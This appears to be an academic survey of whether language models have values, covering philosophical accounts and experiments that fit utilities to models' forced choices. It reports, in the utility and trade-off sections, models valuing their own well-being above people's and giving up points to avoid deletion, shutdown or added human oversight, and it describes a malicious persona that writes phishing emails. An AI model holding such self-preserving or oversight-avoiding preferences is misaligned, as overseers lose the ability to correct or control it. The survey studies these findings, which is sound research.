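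They think language models can meet these criteria. If a user says that Lu is a professor of French history and then asks about Lu, a model may answer that Lu teaches, holds office hours and reads French. A complete explanation of these answers would include the training data and billions of weights. "It believes that Lu is a professor of French history" predicts most of the same answers in a few words. Even an invented fact can fit the pattern. A model that claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard will probably also say that Lu's office is in Cambridge.

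On this view, interpreters can be wrong. Someone who talked with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple scripted rules, might insist that it had beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald say that this person would be mistaken, because describing ELIZA as a lookup table predicts its replies better, including its blunders. They don't expect research into the internals of language models to undermine the case that those models have beliefs, just as neuroscience hasn't undermined it for people, because the explanations such research produces are too complicated to use. This forecast could be wrong. If a model's candour turned out to depend on a short list of trigger phrases, for example, the list would be as simple as the value and would predict the model's behaviour better.

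Lederman and Mahowald allow for some inconsistency, since people also make slips of the tongue and misremember things. Too much inconsistency makes an ascription too inaccurate or too weak to explain anything, but they do not say where the threshold lies. The exchange rate between lives ascribed to GPT-4o may not meet their criterion of power. The fitted utilities are easy to use and predict forced choices well, but a number that works only when the model must answer "A" or "B" covers a narrow range of circumstances.

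DeVita argues that interpretationism is far too permissive. It lets us say that the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess, or that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to clean the flat, and he thinks such descriptions do not match reality. Mental terms also carry assumptions about living minds. Philosophers do not agree on what belief and desire are, so applying the words to AI systems is likely to cause confusion.

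An interpretationist can treat the vacuum cleaner as Dennett treated the thermometer, and say that it has no desires if its cleaning program explains its behavior better than desires would. A critic may object that a successful explanation can still fail to match reality. The interpretationist can reply that this objection assumes a desire is something beyond the pattern of behavior, which she denies. The worry that words like "wants" mislead people is harder to answer, because people who hear that a model wants something may well conclude that it also has feelings.

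Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes a more cautious vocabulary of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire if one can interpret its behaviour as showing that desire, whether or not the desire is genuine. DeVita finds the resulting explanations hollow and fears that they could miss rich states peculiar to AI systems. He would replace desire with a "D-state", a diagram in which a system takes a query, combines it with relevant information, ranks the possible outputs relative to some goal and returns the best. This avoids the word "desire", but the diagram includes a goal and a ranking, and the original problem was how to establish those.

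### Inner states with a causal role

Representationalists hold that a desire is an inner state that represents what the system wants and plays the right part in producing its behaviour. On this view, the assistant values honesty if something inside it represents honest answers and steers it towards them. Its behaviour is only evidence of the value. If two interpreters disagree about whether the inner state exists, at least one is wrong.

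Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a system in which such a state is easy to find. Researchers built a simulated town called Smallville, whose residents are language agents. Each agent combines a language model with text files that store its observations, plans and goals. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program passed this goal to the language model when the agent planned its day, and the agent invited other residents and asked what activities they would like. An investigator could open the file, read the goal, delete it and see whether the invitations stop, but a language model on its own has no such file.

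In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They collect five conditions on representation from existing theories: internal states should carry information about the world, cause behaviour, support familiar kinds of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and owe their role to a selective process such as evolution or training. They argue that language models meet all five. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They then trained a smaller network to classify each square as black, white or empty from the first network's internal activity, and its error rate was 1.7 per cent.

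A network can represent a game board without wanting to win. Goldstein and Levinstein think the way language models play games suggests planning, but they leave open whether the models' dispositions are stable enough for them to have beliefs and desires. Some sceptics doubt even that the models represent the world, because training rewards only the prediction of words. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text about it, just as some grasp of physics would help in predicting a physics textbook. This reply supports attributing beliefs more than attributing values, because a network needs a good model of honesty to predict what an honest reviewer would write, but it need not favour honesty over flattery.

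Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Recording which concepts are active would not be enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system is representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The log would also have to record the type of attitude, since even a complete thought could be a goal, a prediction or a supposition.

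Theories of what an inner state represents usually appeal to information (what the state correlates with) or use (what it makes the system do). Desire depends heavily on use. Roughly, a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. Correlation is therefore not enough to identify a desire. For example, Anthropic researchers found a component in one Claude model that is active when the model flatters people. Chalmers points out that one can flatter without having any concept of flattery, so the component may correspond to a habit rather than a goal. Goals are also harder to check than beliefs. Researchers can check a network's belief that an Othello square is black by looking at the board, but they have no independent record of what a network wants.

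Chalmers notes that theories based on use often leave it indeterminate what a state represents. Suppose a component steers the assistant towards honest answers, and in training the honest answers were always the ones users called honest. The component could represent honesty or being called honest by users. A representationalist may expect further tests to separate the two, or may accept that the network never distinguished between them. In that case, two interpreters could describe the component differently without either being wrong.

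Chalmers responds to the objection that AI systems have no minds, and therefore no attitudes to log, by saying that one can define attitudes that do not require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees Fahrenheit. This avoids the dispute about minds, but if thermostats have goals, learning that a language model has them tells us very little.

### Values as make-believe

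In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) claims that a chatbot's text is literally meaningless, because leading theories of meaning require intentions, conventions or links to the world that chatbots lack. People still learn from chatbots, which Mallory attributes to a game of make-believe in which the text is a prop, much as a doll is when children treat it as a baby. Such games can convey facts. For example, saying that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot invites listeners to imagine Italy as a boot and tells them where Crotone is.

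Mallory writes about the meaning of text, but the account extends easily to values. "The assistant values honesty" would not be literally true, but it would be correct within a game that treats the assistant as a person. The prop still limits what players may properly imagine. Readers may imagine that Sherlock Holmes lived near Regent's Park, even if no story mentions it, because the real Baker Street is near the park. Similarly, if the assistant's transcripts are full of flattery, players should not imagine it as candid. Transcripts therefore matter to a fictionalist much as they do to Dennett. Two groups could also play by different rules, so that one calls the assistant honest and the other calls it tactless, without either being mistaken.

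Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, thought that people who talked to it as if to an intelligent listener were deluded. His secretary had watched him write the program, but she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Mallory replies that the secretary could rationally imagine an intelligent listener while believing there was none, though she could not rationally believe both that there was one and that there was none. He grants that some users are deluded.

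Lederman and Mahowald raise a different problem for anyone who denies that the text has meaning. A language model asked for a story that gives a historical figure a new name may call Robespierre "Marion Starlight". The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though nobody had used it for him before, and the simplest explanation is that the model intended to name him. A fictionalist can answer that the name refers to him only within the game. Lederman and Mahowald concede that apparent meaning is not decisive evidence of meaning, so the example counts somewhat against fictionalism but does not refute it.

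### Weights, conversations and characters

Each of these views except fictionalism needs something that actually has the values, and there are several candidates in a language model. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the arguments. The weights are an awkward choice because they stay the same throughout a conversation and produce very different behaviour in different conversations. The hardware is no better, because one conversation may pass from a server in New York to others in Texas and California, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once.

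Another candidate is the running instance, regardless of which machines run it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one step of the computation to the next, so any lasting participant is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also stores intermediate results for each earlier word and uses them as it writes. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", an internal feature for "rabbit" became active before the new line began and then influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

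These stored results are lost when the model changes. If a service switches models halfway through the line, the new model rereads the transcript, computes its own intermediate results and might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains one mind after another. Chalmers identifies the participant with the thread of conversation, which can continue through the switch. But if the two models have different values, a value ascribed to the thread mixes the values of both.

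Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a reason to look for values in the character instead. They propose that a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's summary for the public, *The persona selection model*, compares the network to an author or an actor, and the user is talking to one of its characters. It also reports that Claude once told Anthropic employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. This is hard to understand as a belief of the network, but it makes more sense as a belief of a character that the network assembled from descriptions of people. An author can write a cruel character without being cruel, so evidence that the Assistant is honest is not yet evidence about the network that plays it.

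Beckmann and Butlin argue that personas may be where the minds are. They count a role as a persona only if it is a stable profile that one can recognise in different conversations, with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. They report that an assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books, still refuses harmful requests, whereas a model that has taken on the character more deeply does not. They also cite a study that recorded the internal activity of three open models in 275 roles. In one model, 4 directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles, while the other two models needed 8 and 19. The main direction separated roles like teacher and librarian from roles like ghost and demon.

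It is less certain whether personas have natural boundaries. They do if models tend to settle into a few distinct regions of this space, but if the roles shade into one another, researchers have to decide where one persona stops and another starts. Beckmann and Butlin find partial evidence for three regions: the assistant, a malicious persona, and a persona called Aura that claims to be conscious. In a small experiment, they took a conversation that had turned a model into Aura and edited the stored results of its earlier replies without changing the text. They asked it ten times who it was. The unedited model always called itself a ghost in the machine, and the edited one always called itself a language model, so the text did not determine which persona answered.

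On what Beckmann and Butlin call the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of one conversation in which a single persona is active. On the model-persona view, it is the set of mechanisms that produces a persona wherever that persona appears, so Aura would be the same mind in every conversation with that model. Both views have a predictive advantage over a proposal by other philosophers, which is to predict a running instance by ascribing to it the desires to be helpful, honest and harmless, plus any goals in the prompt. Beckmann and Butlin note that this proposal doesn't predict Aura, which can appear without anyone asking for it.

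The case of Phineas Gage suggests that a mind can survive a change of character. Gage was a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his brain, but people still regard him as one person throughout. Beckmann and Butlin reply that bodily continuity matters in Gage's case but should carry less weight for a language model. They concede that memory poses a harder problem, because a new persona has access to the stored results of the whole conversation. On the instance-persona view, it would therefore begin already connected to another mind's thoughts. Their experiments also suggest that the persona lapses while the model reads the user's words, which makes it hard to say that its mind lasts through the conversation. They conclude that the running instance and both kinds of persona are serious candidates for being the mind.

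### The same transcripts with different bearers

Beckmann and Butlin report that conversations about risky financial advice can push a model into the malicious persona without any change to its weights. Suppose a researcher has 100 transcripts from one model, with the assistant persona active in 60 and the malicious persona in the other 40. Each ends with a choice between writing a poem and writing a phishing email, a message that tricks people into giving up their passwords. The last column gives the fitted preference for the poem in log-odds.

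| Bearer | Chose the poem | Chose the phishing email | Fitted preference for the poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 59 | 41 | 0.36 |
| Assistant persona | 57 | 3 | 2.94 |
| Malicious persona | 2 | 38 | −2.94 |

If the values belong to the weights, the model gives opposite answers to the same question and seems almost indifferent overall. Each persona, however, has a strong and consistent preference, and probes of networks' internal activity also suggest that preferences vary with the persona. The overall figure of 0.36 therefore depends on which conversations the researcher collected. It would rise to 1.82 with 90 assistant transcripts and 10 malicious ones, even if the weights and each persona's behaviour stayed the same. A running instance's choices are consistent if one persona lasts throughout, but contradictory if the persona shifts and the researcher asks both before and after.

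The consistency of the personas is evidence only if the researcher sorted the transcripts without looking at the choices. If the researcher labelled every transcript with a phishing email "malicious", the personas would look perfectly consistent even if the model had chosen at random. Sorting by the model's answers to unrelated questions avoids this. A researcher can also ascribe a consistent value to the weights, the conditional value of favouring whatever the active persona favours. This predicts the choices equally well, but using it still requires knowing which persona is active and what that persona prefers.

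### Realism, relativity and use without commitment

A realist holds that some fact about the system makes it true or false that the assistant values honesty, regardless of how anyone tries to find out. The fact might be an inner state or a pattern of the kind Dennett thought real. This position is risky because a realist should expect well-designed instruments to agree, and should expect a change to whatever carries the value to affect behaviour in situations that nobody used to identify it. The realist also has to say what has the value, and the arguments about personas have not settled that.

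Others may hold that a value ascription is true only relative to an interpretive structure. The preference of 2.94 belongs to the assistant persona, and 0.36 belongs to the weights over one particular mix of conversations. Similarly, a passenger can be at rest relative to a train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both are facts. Physics provides a formula for getting from one speed to the other, and in the transcripts the proportions of the two personas connect the two preferences. Without a similar rule connecting forced choices to, say, advice in ordinary conversation, a value ascribed relative to one implies nothing about the other.

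The quasi-desire and make-believe accounts also let people talk about a model's values without committing to either position. A publisher deciding whether to use the assistant for feedback on manuscripts needs only good forecasts of what it will say, but someone asking whether it is wrong to override the assistant's preferences needs to know whether anything really has them.

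## Utility functions fitted to forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues made the boldest realist claim about language models' values when they concluded, from forced choices between pairs of outcomes, that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". They assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. Some describe something happening to the model ("You receive a kayak"), and others describe public events, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact. Eighteen open models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o, then chose between pairs of these outcomes, with each pair shown in both orders.

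### Fitting the utilities

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs. Asking a model about every pair ten times in each order would take about 2.5 million questions, so Mazeika and colleagues tested only a selection. They started with random pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted a first set of utilities. They then repeatedly added pairs whose fitted utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. A model's choice between a kayak and a pet parrot is much more informative than its choice between a kayak and an asteroid impact, which is easy to predict. For the same number of questions, this method gave more accurate utilities than choosing pairs at random. However, it could easily miss a surprising choice between two outcomes that the first fit placed far apart.

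The utilities come from a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It plays the same role as the Bradley–Terry formula for reward models, but it gives each outcome two numbers instead of one. An outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the system picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is therefore

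P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

Suppose outcomes A, B and C have means of 1.0, 0.5 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The denominator is √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71 for every pair. A beats B with probability Φ(0.5/0.71) ≈ 76 per cent, and B beats C with the same probability. The gap between A and C is twice as large, so A beats C with probability Φ(1.0/0.71) ≈ 92 per cent.

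Suppose the language model picks A over C only 40 per cent of the time, while the neighbouring pairs stay at 76 per cent. Its majority choices then form a cycle, with A over B, B over C, and C over A. No choice of means can produce this, because under the formula the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Changing the standard deviations doesn't help, because when both neighbouring pairs are at 76 per cent, the formula can put the outer pair anywhere above 76 per cent but never below it. If all the standard deviations are equal, the best fit gets all three rates wrong, predicting roughly 55 per cent for each neighbouring pair and just over 60 per cent for the outer one.

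The number of trials matters here too. In 20 trials, 40 per cent is 8 choices of A, which a model could easily produce if it were indifferent between A and C. There would then be no true cycle, but utilities of this kind would still fit the choices poorly.

### What the fits showed

Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. More capable models made more decisive choices, which persisted when the order of the options was swapped. Because decisive choices can still be arbitrary, they also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Cycles became much rarer with scale, occurring in under 1 per cent of triples in the largest models, compared with the 25 per cent expected from tossing a coin for every pair. The fitted utilities also predicted choices on held-out pairs more accurately as models grew.

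These are real regularities, since about a thousand fitted numbers cannot reproduce more than a hundred thousand arbitrary choices. But they are weaker evidence of a fine-grained ordering than they may seem. Imagine a system that sorts the 500 outcomes into six equal grades, from terrible to excellent, but has no preferences within a grade and settles each pair there by a single coin toss. A cycle among three outcomes can occur only if all three share a grade, so the system's cycle rate would be about 1/36 × 1/4, or 0.7 per cent. Utilities that captured only the grades would still predict about 92 per cent of its choices between random pairs.

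To test whether the utilities depended on how they asked the questions, Mazeika and colleagues varied the prompts for GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Korean. They also changed the punctuation and capitalisation, added typing errors, rephrased the questions, and labelled the options "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2". In another check, they put the questions after long software-engineering logs. The resulting utilities correlated highly with one another, and far more than randomly generated utilities did. Correlations also stayed above 0.99 when they changed the temperature, which controls how randomly answers are sampled.

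A high correlation across such a varied list mostly shows that good outcomes still rank above bad ones. If two normally distributed sets of utilities correlate at 0.95, a pair of outcomes one standard deviation apart in the first set has about a 2 per cent chance of reversing order in the second. For a pair a tenth of a standard deviation apart, the chance is about 41 per cent. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, add that such checks test only incidental changes to a prompt, not changes to the setting in which a developer deploys the model.

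### From utilities to exchange rates

An exchange rate requires outcomes that differ in quantity. Mazeika and colleagues wrote outcomes of the form "N units of X", such as numbers of lives in different countries, and fitted utilities to them in the usual way. They then drew a curve through the utilities for each good:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

The logarithm builds in diminishing returns, so going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. Goods that the curve fitted badly were left out. Quantities of two goods are worth the same if their curves give the same utility, so fixing one quantity and solving for the other gives the exchange rate.

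For example, suppose the curves for American and Japanese lives both have a slope a of 0.5, and the Japanese curve is 1.15 higher throughout. One Japanese life then has the same utility as e^(1.15/0.5) ≈ 10 American lives. If the gap between the curves were 0.8 instead, the exchange rate would be about 5. Because the rate depends exponentially on the gap, modest errors in utility produce large errors in the rate, especially when the slope is shallow.

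The slopes may also differ. If the Japanese curve had a slope of 0.6, one Japanese life would still match 10 American lives, but 100 Japanese lives would match about 2,500, or 25 for each Japanese life. The exchange rate between the two countries' lives would then vary with the number of lives, and a published figure would depend on which quantities the researcher compared or how the researcher averaged the rates.

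By this method, GPT-4o valued roughly ten Christian lives as much as one atheist life. It also put its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AI systems above that of some people. Mazeika and colleagues regard these rates as values that only a large-scale analysis can expose. Other experiments would have to test whether the rates persist when a model is allowed to answer that it has no preference, or when the choice comes up during a task.

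### The case for emergent values

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a language model does more than repeat opinions from its training data, one question at a time. They sampled each answer separately, and nothing in the procedure forced the answers to agree. They would not expect isolated opinions to fit into one ordering, let alone to fit better as models became more capable.

They also tested whether the utilities obey expected utility theory, a theory of rational choice in which a gamble's utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If $100 has a utility of 2 and nothing has a utility of 0, an even chance of either should have a utility of 1. They fitted the utilities of gambles from the models' choices and found that departures from this rule shrank with scale. The same was true when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For instance,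 the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the weighted average for the individual candidates.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some things as a means to others, using 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. The larger the model, the more closely the utilities of the starting situations tended to match the value of the endings they were likely to lead to. The match broke down when the probabilities were unrealistic, such as when hard work made a promotion less likely. They infer that the models value some outcomes because of what those outcomes lead to.

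One example supports the interpretation of position effects as indifference. When GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car when the amount was $1,000.

Evidence from outside the forced choices also supports the fitted utilities. Simple classifiers could predict them from the models' internal activity, and in open-ended questions the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. Utilities were also more alike among more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues attribute this to overlapping training data and accept that one could call it a kind of bias. But they argue that a bias this structured, which a system can also use to choose actions, deserves to be called a value system.

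They then tried to change the values. They used a language model to simulate an assembly of American citizens and trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the assembly's choices. Llama's agreement with the assembly on held-out questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

### What a good fit establishes

Even if one ordering summarises a model's choices, the model may not have used that ordering to make them. It might instead answer by predicting which outcome most people would call better. Choices made this way would be largely transitive, sensible about gambles and in favour of hard work that leads to promotion. They would also converge as models improved, because better models would predict the same public's answers more accurately. The exchange rates are harder to explain this way, since few people would openly say that an atheist's life is worth ten Christian lives. But the exchange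 rates are also the results most sensitive to small errors in the utilities.

The fit also doesn't show that the ordering holds elsewhere. Every outcome has its own free mean and standard deviation, so the held-out pairs only recombine outcomes the procedure has already measured, and the utilities imply nothing about an outcome outside the original 500. Training on the assembly's choices has a similar limitation. It used about 10,000 questions on 373 outcomes, so nearly every outcome in the held-out questions must have appeared in training. *Do LLMs Have Desires* provides a different kind of evidence. It repeats the paired-choice procedure on more recent models to see whether the resulting preferences affect how well the models work.

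### Changing how much is at stake

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this principle in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by varying one property, which made a seven-step ladder. On one ladder, a person feels a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes at the bottom, is happy in the middle, and feels more intense happiness than ever before at the top. GPT-5.5 checked the ladders, and 100 passed.

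Ajayi and colleagues used the original forced-choice prompt. When they compared steps on the same ladder, models chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. They then compared all seven steps with each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair, and recorded how often the model chose the step. This share should never fall as the steps get better. Across 16 model configurations, it rose or stayed level throughout in only 59.5 per cent of series. In one example from *Incoherent Values?*, a summary for general readers by the researchers' lab, MINT, the fixed alternative was saving one alligator from death. The model GLM-4.5 Hybrid became less likely to choose human happiness over the alligator when the happiness increased from mild to ordinary, and again when it increased from the person's happiest moment to something even better.

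The test is strict because one fall anywhere in a series counts as failure. If falls were independent and equally likely at each of the six transitions, a pass rate of 59.5 per cent would mean a fall at about 8 per cent of transitions. A simple regression using a step's position predicted held-out choices well and did much worse when Ajayi and colleagues shuffled the positions, so the steps also carried information about the choices.

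They describe a failure as a cycle, in which the model prefers the better version to the original, the original to the alternative, and the alternative to the better version. A drop in the share from 90 to 10 per cent produces such a cycle, but a drop from 95 to 90 per cent does not, because the model still prefers both versions to the alternative. Ajayi and colleagues report that most shares were close to 0 or 100 per cent, which suggests that many of the drops were reversals, but the headline figure counts both kinds of drop.

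A series can also pass because the model ignores the steps. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1 per cent, but only 58.0 per cent of its series showed a statistically reliable rise, so at least 22 per cent passed without one. Some of these are surely legitimate, since even the best version of a minor pleasure may be less important than preventing a war. Others may have passed because the model overlooked the property that varied.

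The ladders may be flawed. GPT-5.5 judged whether each step changed only the intended property, and only 9 of the original 146 ladders clearly passed. Ajayi and colleagues removed those with strong evidence of a problem but kept the inconclusive ones, so at least 91 of the final 100 were inconclusive. They acknowledge that some neighbouring steps may be too similar for a model to tell apart. The models' accuracy in direct comparisons partly addresses this concern, but a difference that is obvious side by side may be hard to notice when the model sees only one version.

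In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) told models to maximise their points in a game by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. Choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as deletion, shutdown, more human oversight or less computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In a separate version, choosing 2 earned the model free time. They tested eight models on six kinds of consequence, making 48 combinations, and collected 50 answers at each level of severity.

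In 23 of the 48 combinations, the level had a statistically significant effect on how often the model chose 3. Mikaelson and colleagues counted only 5 of the 48 (10.4 per cent) as showing meaningful coherence, which required a sizeable effect and a shift in one direction, either gradual or sharp. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gradually gave up points as restrictions on its capabilities became more severe. Claude Opus 4.1 chose 3 when the level of deletion was 0 and avoided it at every higher level.

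A model that always chose 3 would be perfectly consistent and would be doing exactly what the prompt told it to do, but it would count as having no trade-off and therefore no meaningful coherence. Opus 4.1 never varied its choices over shutdown, computing power, capability restrictions or free time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always choosing 3 to never choosing it as capability restrictions increased, but Mikaelson and colleagues classed this as weak because the shift was irregular. The 10.4 per cent figure is best understood as the share of cases in which a model traded points for something else in an orderly way.

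Even an orderly trade-off could be strategic, because a deleted model can't earn points in later rounds. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore repeated the game and told the models it was the final round. The results did not fit a purely strategic explanation, though this check used only ten answers at each level.

### Putting a price on preferences

Exchange rates depend on how far apart outcomes are in utility, as well as on how they are ranked. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether models size these gaps consistently when they answer in dollars. They gave six models a description of a traveller or tenant and asked what that person would pay. The answers are judgments about someone else's preferences, so they are not direct evidence of the models' own values, but they show whether one utility function can account for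 a model's numerical answers to different questions.

Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $400 for a flight that costs $300, and at most $500 for another that costs $350. The first flight leaves the traveller $100 better off and the second $150. If asked what change in the second flight's price would make the two equally attractive, the model should give an increase of $50.

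Ford and colleagues compared such answers for flights, apartments and hotels, testing six models on nine sets of questions each and averaging 15 responses to each question. Five models departed from any single utility function by more than chance in all nine sets, and the sixth did so in four. The best-fitting utilities had typical errors of 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9 to 44.9 per cent for hotels. The two ways of valuing the same difference disagreed reliably in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. But they clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2 to 13 per cent, so the order of the offers was far more robust than the amounts placed on the differences. Ford and colleagues did not test people, who also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay.

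### Whether the tests conflict

| Test | What the researchers varied | Standard for coherence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Which two outcomes the model compares | Choices do not form cycles | Under 1% cycles in the largest models |
| Ajayi and colleagues | How much of one property an outcome has | A better version is never chosen less often | Met in 59.5% of series |
| Mikaelson and colleagues | Severity of a cost, or size of a reward | Orderly trade-off against points | Met in 5 of 48 combinations |
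| Ford and colleagues | Form of a question about price | Dollar amounts agree | All six models failed overall |

Most of these results are compatible. The imaginary system with six grades would form few cycles among random outcomes but could easily fail on a ladder whose steps fell in the same grade as the alternative. A model can also rank hotels consistently while giving inconsistent figures for how much better one is than another. Together, the results are stronger evidence for a broad ordering of outcomes than for precise distances between them. That counts against taking GPT-4o's exchange rates at face value, although none of the stricter tests measured those rates directly.

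The tests do conflict over scale. Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence increased with capability. In Ajayi and colleagues' test, the medium-sized version of GPT-5.4 passed more often than the largest, by 54.1 to 41.3 per cent without reasoning and by 74.3 to 58.6 per cent with it. Reasoning before answering raised the pass rate in five of the six models tested both ways. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the outputs of larger ones may make the small ones more coherent, in which case size would be a poor guide. But Llama 3.1 8B, a much less capable model that appears in both studies, passed in 60.0 per cent of series, slightly more than the largest GPT-5.4 with reasoning. It did not pass by ignoring the steps, since 81.5 per cent of its series showed a reliable rise, compared with 66.3 per cent for GPT-5.4.

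## Experiments that change the question format or the task context

A model's choices can be consistent with one another and still depend on how the researcher asked for them. Researchers can measure this dependence by changing only the question while keeping the model and the outcomes it chooses between fixed. Some experiments only add an answer option, while others replace the question with a writing task.

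### Adding a neutral option

Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between lives in different countries, with no option to say they mattered equally. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison with the same model and countries, using a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle and a four-point scale with no middle option. They ran every pair of countries in both orders, three times each. GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison on the five-point scale, but on the four-point scale it favoured some countries over others, much as in the original experiment.

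Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking of countries comes mainly from forcing a choice. This is a serious problem for the claim that GPT-4o values lives unequally, but the ranking may still reflect a real preference. Training may have taught the model to give the neutral answer whenever it can, and a five-point scale may round small leanings to the midpoint. An employer who says two candidates are equally good may still pick the same one every time she has to choose. The experiment also scored countries rather than measuring exchange rates between lives. A more direct test would ask the model to choose between saving one Japanese person, saving five Americans, and "No preference". A model that values all lives equally should save the five, while a model with the reported exchange rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life should save the one.

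Other format changes affected the results. Khan and colleagues gave five models survey questions, sometimes reversing the order of the answers or asking for only an answer's label. These changes often shifted a model's average by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another test, models rated job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone. For letters that contrasted a long-term with a short-term outlook, the ratings clustered around 4 when the model answered directly, but spread from 1 to 5 when it had to explain its reasoning first.

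In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied how neutral answers affect the match between stated and revealed preferences in 24 models. They measured stated preferences, or what a model says it favours in the abstract, by asking which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority. They measured revealed preferences, or what a model's choices in concrete cases favour, using 3,000 dilemmas in which each action served different values. Both methods produced a ranking of the same 16 values. They compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

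| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| "Equal" or "depends" allowed | Forced choice | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| "Equal" or "depends" allowed | "Equal" or "depends" allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Models gave neutral answers to between 48 and 100 per cent of the abstract questions. Mahajan and colleagues left these answers out of the rankings, arguing that this removes weak preferences and keeps firm ones. The rise in the second row supports this argument and suggests that a model's firm priorities carry over from abstract questions to particular cases.

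The fall in the third row is harder to interpret. If a model answers "depends" to 95 per cent of the dilemmas, only 150 decisive choices remain for ranking 16 values, so the ranking will be mostly noise. A low correlation would then be weak evidence of whether the model has stable priorities. "Depends" may also be an accurate answer, since a model could have a consistent view about each kind of case without ranking privacy above truthfulness in general.

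More capable models showed a closer match between stated and revealed preferences when the abstract questions allowed neutral answers (a rank correlation of 0.58 across the 16 models with a capability score), but not when both the abstract questions and the dilemmas forced a choice. Mahajan and colleagues also put a model's own stated ranking into its instructions before it faced the dilemmas. This did not reliably improve the match, and it made the match worse for the Claude models.

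*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) also connected abstract values to concrete cases, by naming the values in the text of everyday dilemmas. It then checked whether each decision stayed the same. Decisions were generally more consistent in larger models and in models with more alignment training, though one small Llama model was an exception.

### Decisiveness mistaken for a difference in values

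Suppose one model chooses honesty over kindness in 95 per cent of trials and another does so in 60 per cent. The gap is 35 percentage points, but both models favour honesty. If the second model had chosen honesty in 40 per cent of trials, it would have favoured kindness. An average gap across many dilemmas combines these two kinds of difference, so two models can seem to have different values when one merely chooses the same value more consistently.

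A rate near 50 per cent may come from a model always giving the same label as its answer, rather than from a weak preference between the options. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, 40 times each, and swapped the labels "A" and "B" in half the trials. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 trials under each labelling. It therefore chose each option exactly half the time, the rate expected from a model with no preference between them. Won, Jang and Kim call this a position lock.

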